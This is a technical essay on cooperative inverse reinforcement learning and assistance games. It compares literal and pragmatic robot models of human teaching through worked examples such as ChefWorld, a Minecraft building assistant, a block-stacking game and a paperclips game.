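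The equations require the human to know b, the robot's belief. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that real people can't observe this belief, and assume that she can infer it from the robot's behaviour, with the noise in her choices representing her errors. This covers small random mistakes, but not a person's conviction that the robot already knows what she is cooking. Such a person sees no reason to teach, but the robot expects her to, so it misreads her ordinary actions as attempts to teach it.

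### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested the fixed point in 2017 in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. A human and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread, and earn a reward only if they complete the recipe the human has in mind. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the human can't finish the soup by herself.

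In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot that uses standard inference learns too little from this and never corrects its mistake. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew the robot was watching for a signal, would have added the spinach. It concludes she wants soup and finishes it with her. The human takes the same actions in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

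With four recipes, and a robot that initially considers them equally likely, the success rates were as follows.

| Simulated human | Human ignores the robot's learning; standard inference | Teaching human; pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Fully rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the human is so erratic that neither method does much better than picking a recipe at random and cooking it perfectly, which would succeed 25 percent of the time. The gap between the methods grows quickly as she becomes more consistent. At β = 2.5 the teaching pair does about as well as standard inference does with a perfectly rational human.

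In the right-hand column, the human follows exactly the equations that the robot uses to interpret her, which no real cook will do. Both players also change between the two columns, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gain comes from her teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation of it.

### Planning without searching over the human

Solving these games was slow because the coordinator's POMDP has a huge number of actions, though few hidden states. Each action includes a complete decision rule for the human. With |A^H| human actions and |Θ| values of θ, there are |A^H|^|Θ| possible rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any of the robot's actions. If Ines has four actions, there are 16 rules when she might want either of two drinks and more than a million when she might want any of ten.

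Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this search. Because the human knows everything relevant, the planner can fix how the robot will respond to each of her actions and then calculate which action she would take for each θ, without considering the other rules.

Their planner builds conditional plans, working backwards from the end of the game. A plan σ specifies the robot's action now, a^R, and a function v that assigns a follow-up plan to each action the human might take. Let α_σ(s) be the expected reward of following σ from s, where s now includes θ. For the human, the value of taking action a^H is

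Q_H(s, a^H, σ) = Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · α_{v(a^H)}(s′),

and a rational human takes the action with the highest value. The modified Bellman update, the step that passes values back from one turn to the turn before, is then

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a^H of Q_H(s, a^H, σ).

Malik and colleagues prove that this update still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory of each planning step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. For a human who makes mistakes, the planner replaces the maximum with an average weighted by how likely she is to take each action. Those probabilities can follow any rule that derives them from her Q-values, whereas the 2017 equations covered only the exponential rule.

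With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the modified one solved problems with up to six recipes in under a third of a second. Both methods scaled worse with added ingredients. With three ingredients, the standard method hit its two-hour limit and the modified one took five seconds. Approximate planners also improved, and Malik and colleagues solved a problem with about 10 billion states.

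Faster planning made it possible to examine the solutions. In one game, a sandwich takes two slices of bread and one portion of meat, while tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each turn, each player prepares one item or nothing. The robot starts with the meat. A human who ignores the robot's learning picks at random among the ingredients in her recipe, so she may pick bread, which both recipes use. In the CIRL solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because it knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, whereas bread might have confused it. The CIRL pairs prepared the right recipe every time, while the pairs using standard inference failed up to half the time.

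A further simulation with four recipes separated the two players' contributions by pairing robots with humans they weren't trained for. Averaged over four kinds of robot, teams with a teaching human succeeded 94 percent of the time if she was rational and 91 percent if she was noisy. Teams with a human who ignored the robot's learning succeeded 70 and 41 percent of the time, respectively. Even a robot trained to expect a rational human who ignored its learning got the recipe right every time when a rational human taught it. Most of the advantage in this simulation therefore came from the human's behavior, which a robot's designer doesn't control.

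Malik and colleagues also ran what they called a very preliminary study with 12 people, most of them men with technical backgrounds. Each participant played two-turn cooking games with a CIRL robot and a standard one. The CIRL robot's overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), though it was clear in the hardest problems, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot, but this may partly be because the researchers had told them which robot expected lessons. Many participants reported acting the same way with both robots, which is more informative than their preference. One said that with either robot, she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

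### Who commits first

The human in Malik and colleagues' calculation responds to a complete robot plan, but only inside the planner. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), she does so in the game itself. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy and reveals it, and the human then chooses hers. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. She no longer needs to model the robot's beliefs, because the revealed policy already determines what it will do.

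Suppose the human is crossing a maze and the robot controls the doors. When the robot commits to a policy for opening them, it in effect lays out the maze, so she faces an ordinary single-agent planning problem. Her route is evidence about where the rewards are. After each episode, the robot discards every reward function under which that route would not have been optimal.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the human always responds optimally, the robot loses nothing by committing to a policy first, because its half of the best joint policy is also its best commitment. The robot can also choose a policy for what the human's response will reveal about her reward function. Their Theorem 2 assumes a robot that can give the human's world any dynamics. Such a robot has a policy for which her optimal response is consistent only with the true reward function, up to rescaling and an added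 constant. They call this assumption very strong, and a robot that can only open doors or fetch tins falls far short of it.

Commitment is harder when the human is noisy, meaning she is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes errs. There may then be no single robot policy that is best from every starting state. Standard planning methods rely on such a policy, so Kleine Büning and colleagues use approximations instead.

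In the main simulation, a human and a robot move a cart around a grid of 49 cells to collect three rewards, and the robot can unlock two of the four doors around the cart at a time. After a few episodes, a robot that kept changing the maze lost less reward per episode than one that had learned from the human's behaviour in a single maze. This was also true when the human was noisy but fairly consistent (β = 10) and the robot had to guess her policy from her routes. Seeing more routes through the same maze also helped, but less than seeing routes through new mazes.

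The human in this model thinks only about the current episode. If she expects another maze tomorrow, she has the same reason to teach as the human in the paperclips game, and a robot that assumes her route was optimal for today's maze will misread it. Commitment therefore stops the regress within an episode, but repeated episodes can restart it. The method also needs θ to stay fixed between episodes, because it applies the constraints from all of them to one reward function. If the human's tastes change, the only reward functions that fit all her choices may be useless ones that assign every state the same value.

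Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead keep the human's behavior stable in their 2026 algorithms for repeated play. She uses her past preferences to calculate a good joint plan, follows her half of it and rarely switches plans. The assistant doesn't model her. It keeps a separate record for each of her actions and learns by trial and error which response works best. The pair's losses come from the shortcomings of her plan and the time the assistant takes to adapt after each switch.

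Their results also show that a pair can learn to cooperate without a prior agreement, but more slowly. Without one, the average shortfall from the 63 percent benchmark shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code, in which strings of human actions name assistant policies, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. But the human has to run an optimisation algorithm in her head, so the result is more useful for pairs of machines than for Ines.

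### Freezing the human

A more drastic solution is to fix the human's policy in advance. Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy means solving a POMDP for the robot alone. In this POMDP, θ is part of the hidden state and the human's behaviour is part of how the world changes, as in the hidden-goal MDP.

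Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used this formulation to solve a far larger game than earlier work had. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. She can see a blueprint of the finished house, which serves as θ, but the assistant can't. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

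A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. That search requires predictions of the other player's actions and the reward for each move. In an assistance game, both depend on θ. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next action from the history so far, and uses these predictions in the search.

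Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistant with two others whose training imitated the early stages of chatbot training. One learned to predict human builders, and the other then learned from an expert helper. All three worked with the same simulated human on 1,000 houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
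| Predicts human builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chat assistants, because judging a single move in Minecraft is too hard. (Is a step to the left better than a step up?)

Sixteen people then built with the assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a real expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed other wrong blocks too.

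### What is left of two-way modelling

Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight fixed human models, and the assistant's success depended heavily on which one it was trained with. Two of the models chose actions only to earn reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational human. Both predicted real players poorly and built much too fast, finishing around 80 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for people. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other human models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. These results count against the human model in ChefWorld, but they don't test the fixed point itself, because the reward-driven models had learned to build alone, with no robot to teach.

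The chosen model is based on recordings of five people playing 18 episodes. In half of these, an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint was helping. The model may therefore include, as habits, some of the things people do for the benefit of a partner who is still learning. But the simulated human does not recalculate her behaviour when the assistant's way of learning changes.

The formal definition is stricter still, because it lets the human's policy depend only on the state and θ. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but the corollary there also lets policies depend on the robot's belief. Suppose Ines wants one of four drinks and can only nod or shake her head, neither of which changes the kitchen. Two gestures are enough to single out any of the four. But if her gesture depends only on the state and θ, and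 she doesn't choose at random, the second gesture always repeats the first, and the robot learns only which of two groups her drink is in. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues relaxed this restriction by also giving their imitation models the history of play, because this predicted real players better.

The corrections show that a robot can infer a lot even if it models the human as ignoring it. To infer from one broken block that the whole wall is too tall, the robot needs to know what houses look like and when builders break blocks. It doesn't need to assume that the builder meant to tell it anything. The inference resembles pragmatic reading, but ordinary Bayesian inference about a human who ignores the robot could also produce it.

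Freezing the human's policy is a problem because, by Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper, she may have reason to abandon it once the robot has adapted to it. Participants in the Minecraft study had little time to change their policies, because each built only one house with each assistant. Someone who built with the same assistant every week would probably notice which corrections it generalises from and start making them on purpose.

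## Should the robot assume that it is being taught?

A robot that reads Ines's behaviour as teaching learns more from it if she is teaching, but draws the wrong conclusions if she is only making coffee. Its designer usually has to choose how it will read behaviour before knowing who will use it. In 2017, Fisac and colleagues hoped that robots expecting to be taught would become "more perceptive and competent collaborators". In 2019, Milli and Dragan argued that it is safer to assume that nobody is teaching. In July 2026, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac reopened the question in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, with an example in which the literal robot builds the wrong thing whatever the human does.

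### Two blocks left to place

Lazarski and Fisac cut off the regress of mutual modelling after four levels:

- H0 is a human who acts as if she were working alone. She is noisily rational about the task and ignores what the robot learns.
- R1 is a robot that takes her for H0, which makes it the literal robot. It is noisy too, with its own coefficient β^R.
- H2 is a human who predicts how R1 will respond to each of her actions and chooses with that in mind. She is the pedagogic human.
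- R3 is a robot that takes her for H2 and then picks the best response. It is the pragmatic robot.

R3 simulates the other three in its own planning, and only R3 acts in the real world.

In the example, a human and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks. The human doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the robot learns nothing from her first block. After one block each, they have a stack of two. She wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

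Suppose she places her next block at the side. If she wants the low shape, this is her only good move. If she wants the tall shape, she can place the two blocks in either order, so a perfectly rational H0 starts at the side half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the low shape. R1's belief in the low shape then rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If R1 starts with a probability of 0.2 that the human wants the low shape, that probability rises only to 0.33. R1 still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block. At any prior below one third, a human who wants the low shape gets the tall one either way.

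Lazarski and Fisac call 2b/(1 + b) an inference ceiling, because assuming a more rational human cannot raise the belief above it. A ceiling appears whenever an action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another. If k actions are equally good for the true goal and m for the alternative, seeing an action that is best for both multiplies the odds on the true goal by at most m/k, which is 2 in the block game. If exactly the same actions are best for both goals, the robot learns nothing. Lazarski and Fisac describe the literal robot in that case as incorrigible in the short term, since the human has no move that would correct it before the shape is finished.

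H2 does better because she looks ahead to R1's response. For example, suppose b = 0.2 and β^R = 1. When she wants the tall shape, R1 finishes it correctly 66 percent of the time if she starts at the side and 88 percent of the time if she starts on top, which makes the two moves worth 1.32 and 1.76 points. When she wants the low shape, starting at the side is worth 0.68 points and starting on top loses 0.24. A fully rational H2 therefore starts on top for the tall shape and at the side for the low one. R3's model of her assumes this, so after a single side block R3 assigns probability 1 to the low shape and completes that shape.

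The human doesn't have to be perfectly rational for this to work. With the same numbers and a human β of 5, R3's belief in the low shape after a side block is 71 percent, which is enough for it to build the right thing.

### A clear signal that costs nothing

Stopping at R3 normally only approximates the full fixed point, but Lazarski and Fisac prove that it is exact when a game meets two conditions. First, the actions that are best for H2 under one goal must not be best under any other, so that each goal has its own signal. Second, after the human sends the signal, the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. If both conditions hold, a fully rational human's first action reveals her goal, and the pair goes on to earn what a fully informed pair would earn. No pair of policies can earn more, so neither player can gain by changing policy.

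Finding the solution also takes little compute. The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

The paperclips game meets neither condition, because three possible batches must serve as signals for infinitely many values of θ, and the teacher gives up some reward to send her signal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover games in which teaching reduces the teacher's reward. Lazarski and Fisac also leave the case where one action is the best signal for several goals to later work.

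Even in the block game, the signal depends on mistakes by the R1 that H2 imagines. At a prior below one third, a perfectly rational R1 builds the tall shape every time, so a human who wants the tall shape would have no reason to prefer one order over the other, and a human who wants the low shape would fail with either move. H2 has a preference only because the imagined R1 makes more mistakes after an ambiguous side block than after a clear top block. As R1 becomes more rational, its mistakes become exponentially rarer and her preference shrinks with them.

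To compensate, her choices must become exponentially sharper as β^R rises. Suppose she wants the tall shape and b is 0.2. For her to be nine times as likely to start on top as at the side, Lazarski and Fisac's formulas give a required β of about 5 if β^R is 1, about 32 if β^R is 5, and about 860 if β^R is 10. In the last case, the two moves differ in value to her by about 0.0025 points, which no real person would notice. An R1 that is too erratic also causes trouble, because a robot that barely reacts to evidence gives her little reason to provide any.

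Because β^R describes an imagined robot, the designer can set it to any convenient number and avoid the extremes. Lazarski and Fisac use 1 in most of their charts. But the fact that a value makes the mathematics work is not evidence about how people place blocks.

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse: reading a teacher literally, or reading a literal human as a teacher. Let U(H, R) be the expected payoff that a human and a robot share. In Lazarski and Fisac's numbering of the levels, Milli and Dragan's answer is

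U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R3 is the best response to H2, so no other robot, including R1, does better with her.
2. H2 takes R1's learning into account, so she does at least as well with R1 as H0 does.
3. R1 is the best response to H0, so R3 cannot do better with her.

This holds in any game with a shared payoff, whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the reward function. It also holds when the human doesn't find her best response to R1, as long as teaching doesn't leave the pair worse off than ignoring the robot would. In the block game with b = 0.2 and fully rational players, the four payoffs are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2.

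Milli and Dragan illustrate the two mistakes with a robot that watches someone walk and has to work out whether grass is allowed, knowing that pavement always is. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, while a teacher always chooses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the human walks on the pavement. Starting from even odds, the literal robot becomes two-thirds confident that grass is forbidden, and the pragmatic robot becomes certain of it. If the human was teaching, the literal robot has learned too little, but it can learn more from her next walk. If she was just walking and grass is allowed, the pragmatic robot has ruled out the truth, and it can't recover because later evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

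The ranking supports the literal robot only in that its worst case is better, 1.6 against 1.2 in the block game. But the comparison between the two mistakes changes the human as well as the robot, and a designer can only change the robot. With a teacher, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one. Which does better on average depends on how many people teach, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

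### People who were told to teach

Milli and Dragan's evidence from 2019 counts against the pragmatic robot more than their theorem does. They used paths across coloured tiles that Ho and colleagues collected in 2016 from two groups of people, one only doing the task and the other showing it to a partner. Each robot inferred from the paths which of the eight reward functions was most probable.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Unexpectedly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected. The problem was therefore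 that real teachers differed from the modelled ones, even though the teaching model came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these demonstrations.

One explanation is that some of the people who were told to teach didn't. The teaching model fit better for only 70.0 percent of them, while the literal model fit better for 89.7 percent of the people who were just doing the task. Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent followed the teaching model and the rest followed the literal model. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, and the literal robot's hardly changed.

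They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two policies from move to move. An even mixture fit the whole group best. Adding just 1 percent of either policy to the other predicted people's moves far better than the other policy alone, probably because each pure policy gives almost no probability to some ordinary human moves. If everyone mixed evenly, the pragmatic robot would still be right 97 percent of the time. When they estimated a separate mixture for each person, its accuracy fell to 90 percent again, so the drop came from differences between people.

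This explains only part of the result. At 90 percent, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot tolerates these better, which is their main reason for preferring it.

Human observers did better with the pragmatic reading. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed people demonstrations from the same tile experiment and asked them which colours were safe. They told half of the observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. This hint raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.14, compared with 1.5 for watching someone who really was teaching. Pragmatic reading should make the hint more helpful with real teaching than with ordinary behaviour, but there was no significant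 sign of this. The hint also raised observers' confidence about as much as real teaching did, but improved their accuracy much less. People may be better than the 2019 robot at using a teacher's intentions, but thinking that they are being taught makes them more confident than their accuracy warrants.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by replacing its human model with the more accurate mixture model. The new model predicted the teachers' moves far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function did not improve. They then proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring θ.

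Their example works with any two goals and three actions. Suppose the robot has data on Ines from nine mornings and knows afterwards what she wanted on each.

| First action | Mornings she wanted coffee | Mornings she wanted tea |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the coffee tin | 2 | 0 |
| Fills the kettle | 1 | 2 |
| Takes the tea tin | 0 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. When she wants tea, it assigns a probability of one-third to filling the kettle and two-thirds to taking the tea tin. Model B is the same for coffee but swaps the two tea probabilities. Model A gives the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, and Model B gives them (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008. Model A is the better predictor, since it makes the observed actions four times as probable.

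Now the robot uses each model to infer the drink from the action, starting from even odds. Either tin gives the answer away under both models, so only the three kettle mornings matter. Under Model A, filling the kettle is equally likely for both drinks, so the robot gives the right drink a probability of one half each time, or 1/8 for all three. Under Model B, filling the kettle points to tea with a probability of two thirds. Tea was right on two of the three mornings, so the product is (1/3)(2/3)², or 4/27, which is about 0.15 and beats 1/8. (Milli and Dragan's text has 3 as the last exponent, which would reverse the comparison, but their own probabilities give 2.)

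The example relies on two errors that cancel out. Ines wanted tea on six of the nine mornings, but the robot assumes even odds, and Model B's mistake pushes it back towards tea. If the robot starts from the true proportion of two thirds, Model A is also better at inference, by 0.148 to 0.128. The proof still holds, since it needs only one case. But the same mechanism can't explain the tile results, because every participant there played all eight reward functions equally often, so even odds were correct.

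More generally, a model can become much better at predicting a person's moves while becoming slightly worse at inferring θ from them. Predictive accuracy depends on every move, including those she would make whatever she wanted, whereas inference depends only on how the probability of a move differs from one θ to another.

Later work limits how bad this can get. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, began with a worst case. For any problem with continuous actions, a human can differ from the robot's model by as little as one likes and still lead it to a badly wrong θ. The proof picks out exactly the actions that the robot observed and distorts her behaviour there, which ordinary people have no reason to do. They then proved a reassuring bound:

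E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π* ‖ π̃)].

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred parameter, θ̃. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the assumed policy π̃ predicts the human's real policy π*. The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, a condition on both policies. Roughly, if raising the parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has got better.

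Under that condition, a better predictor lowers the limit on the error. The error can still rise while staying below that limit, so the bound is consistent with Milli and Dragan's example. Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward, both in simulations and with real human demonstrations. The biases they analyse include short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world works. A teacher's detours differ from these biases, and a teaching code need not be log-concave.

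Defaulting to the simple human model also has risks. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows what kind of irrational person it is watching with one that always assumes a noisily rational human. It found that using the wrong model did far more damage than the differences between kinds of irrationality. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) notes that a robot can be wrong about the human's level of teaching, and studies a related error, in which the robot is wrong about what else the human could have chosen. In the worst case, someone picks the best available packet of peanuts and the robot concludes that she wants the opposite. Some versions of this error do much less harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid error may be able to choose a less harmful one. The same logic underlies Milli and Dragan's advice to read people literally.

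### How many people have to be teaching?

Let q be the probability that the next user is a teacher. With a teacher, the pragmatic robot gains G = U(H2, R3) − U(H2, R1) over the literal one. With a literal human, it loses L = U(H0, R1) − U(H0, R3). It is the better bet when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means when

q > L / (G + L).

Neither Milli and Dragan nor Lazarski and Fisac calculate this threshold, but the block game has all the numbers for it. Assume that everyone is fully rational and b is below one third. The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape, so it averages 2(1 − b) points with either human. With a teacher, the pragmatic robot always scores 2. With a literal human who wants the low shape, it also scores 2. But if she wants the tall shape, she starts at the side half the time, and then the pragmatic robot confidently builds the low shape for a score of 0. Its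 average with literal humans is 1 + b. That makes G equal to 2b and L equal to 1 − 3b, and the threshold is

q > (1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

| Prior for the low shape | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Pragmatic robot, teacher | Teachers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2 | 14% |

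When the prior on the low shape is above one third, the two robots make the same moves, so it does not matter which one is used. Below one third, the case for the literal robot gets stronger as the low shape gets rarer. At a prior of 0.01, which Lazarski and Fisac use in one of their charts, nearly everyone would have to be teaching for the pragmatic robot to be the better choice. It would save one person in a hundred from the wrong shape, but give the wrong shape to about half of the literal humans among the other ninety-nine.

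For comparison, 70 percent of instructed teachers fitted the teaching model, which would be enough at a prior of 0.2 but not at 0.1. These teachers had been told to teach a person, so the proportion could be much lower among people using a household robot.

The threshold also depends on habits unrelated to teaching. If literal humans who want the tall shape always start at the side, the proportion needed at b = 0.2 rises from 50 to 75 percent. If they always start on top, the pragmatic robot is the better choice even when nobody is teaching. A designer would have to observe how people stack blocks when they aren't thinking about the robot, which probably varies from person to person.

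A robot can hold a belief about whether it is being taught and weigh its evidence accordingly, instead of committing to either reading. In the block game, a robot that knows the true proportion of teachers switches from one robot's behaviour to the other's exactly at the threshold, so on average it never does worse than the better of the two. Ho and colleagues built an observer of this kind in 2020, and it correctly found more intention to inform in the paths of people who were teaching. But the mixture model also allowed for people who teach only some of the time, and it did not improve Milli and Dragan's robot. The pragmatic robot has other problems, which remain even when it knows who is teaching.

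### Is a responsive robot easier to control?

Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that the pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and that this gives her more control over the outcome.

The block game supports them on one point. A human who wants the low shape always gets it from the pragmatic robot, even if she has never thought of teaching, because starting at the side is her only sensible move. The literal robot never gives it to her when the prior is below one third. Milli and Dragan compare expected payoffs, while Lazarski and Fisac want the human to be able to reach every goal, however unlikely the robot thought it was. Someone designing a robot for people with unusual wants could reasonably accept a lower average payoff to keep every goal reachable.

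But when a literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side, the pragmatic robot builds the low one, whereas the literal robot would have finished the tall one correctly. Another move would have worked, but she couldn't tell from the task that the order mattered, and by the time she finds out, the last block is in place. This kind of control is useful only to someone who knows which of her actions the robot treats as signals. A robot that responds strongly to cues, like the one that took Ines's yawn for an order, will also respond strongly to accidents.

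She might learn to signal if she keeps playing with the pragmatic robot. She loses 2 points every time she starts at the side when she wants the tall shape, which is a far clearer lesson than the tiny differences that H2 has to detect in an imagined R1. With the literal robot at b = 0.2, the order doesn't affect her score, so she has no reason to develop a signal. A pragmatic robot could therefore train people to teach it, and the threshold would matter less in the tenth game than in the first. I think this is the best argument for the pragmatic robot, but Lazarski and Fisac's tests are calculations for the block game and involve no human participants.

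They also reply that pragmatic robots are less prone to overconfidence than literal ones. The works they cite on that problem include *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which deals with people whose objective is not on the robot's list of candidates. Even a robot that tracks its uncertainty goes wrong in that case, because it considers only which candidate is correct, not whether any of them is. The pragmatic robot has the same problem. If the human wants a third shape that also starts with a side block, R3 becomes certain that she wants the low one, while R1's confidence stops at its ceiling. Lazarski and Fisac expect a robot to hold back when it sees an action that is improbable under every goal, but a side block is an ordinary move for someone who wants the low shape.

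### Helping the human to teach

Milli and Dragan end by proposing instead to leave the robot simple and make it easier for people to teach. The tile experiments give this some support, since teaching helped even a literal learner.

Most reward learning still assumes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher, according to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), although people's input routinely falls short of that. Some newer methods look for what a person's teaching failed to cover. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the example of a robot learning to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. If the person's demonstrations sometimes pass close to a laptop and sometimes far from it, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person failed to show that it matters. Many current methods treat the inconsistency as evidence that the person doesn't care about the distance,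 so the robot may carry coffee over the laptop.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* has the robot identify the features it is unsure about and ask for new demonstrations that address them. Real users gave more informative corrections when the robot explained which feature was unclear than when they had no guidance or only watched how it behaved. From the explanation, the person learns some of what the robot has failed to understand, which H2 has to work out for herself. The robot can then also assume that someone it has just asked about the laptop is probably answering the question.

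## Can behaviour identify the reward parameter when its meaning depends on convention?

Fisac and colleagues use an example to show that their fixed point may not be unique. A person has a blue button and a red button, and her robot can pick up a blue object or a red one. If she expects the blue button to get her the blue object, she presses it when she wants blue, and the robot does best to pick up the blue object. If she expects it to get her the red object, she presses it when she wants red, and the robot does best to pick up the red one. Both pairings are equilibria and earn the same reward. A convention is the one of several possible equilibria that settles what each action signals. A robot that doesn't know which convention she is using can't tell what she wants when she presses the blue button.

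Watching her for longer doesn't help. Suppose the robot considers both pairings and both objects equally likely. After one blue press, it is equally likely that she wants blue and uses the matching pairing or that she wants red and uses the reversed one. If θ is fixed, she will press the same button every time, so further presses won't change these odds.

The robot needs information from somewhere else. For instance, if it knows that she wants the blue object on 70 percent of days, and she presses blue on seven days out of ten, the pairing in which blue means blue is about 30 times as probable as the reversed one. But this works only because her wants vary from day to day, which the fixed θ of a single CIRL game rules out. The robot could also watch whether she hands the object back, but it would then have to assume something about what that means.

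### Asking for paperclips with staples

Pressing a button only sends a signal. In the paperclips game, the human's moves also produce things she wants, so their meaning might seem obvious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve the game with the natural code, in which making two paperclips means that the human wants more of them. They don't work out the reversed code, but their payoffs are enough to do so.

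Suppose the robot answers two staples with 90 paperclips, two paperclips with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each.

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 paperclips | 2 + 88θ | 90 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 staples | 90 − 88θ | 2 |

The human does best with two staples when θ is above 49/88 (about 0.557), with two paperclips when it is below 39/88 (about 0.443), and with one of each in between. If she follows this rule, the mean θ is about 0.78 given two staples, 0.5 given one of each, and about 0.22 given two paperclips. The robot's responses are already optimal for these means, so neither player can gain by deviating.

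A human who cares only about paperclips earns 90 points this way, compared with 92 under the natural code. The difference is the value of the two items she makes herself. Averaged over θ, a pair earns 68.28 points with the reversed code and 69.27 with the natural one, so a pair that could agree beforehand would choose the natural code. But once a pair is using the reversed code, neither player gains by switching alone. If the human at θ = 1 made two paperclips instead, the robot would make 90 staples and the pair would earn 2 points.

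The human gives up little by using the reversed code because the robot makes nearly all the items. Suppose she could make k items of one kind or k/2 of each. The reversed code would then be an equilibrium for any k below 80. At 80, even someone who wants only paperclips would do as well by making the mixed batch. The more a robot does for a person, the less her own output limits what her actions can come to mean.

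Interpreting the human's actions by the wrong convention is worse than ignoring them. If the human uses the natural code and the robot assumes the reversed one, they earn about 24.8 points on average, compared with 51.5 if the robot ignored her and always made the mixed batch.

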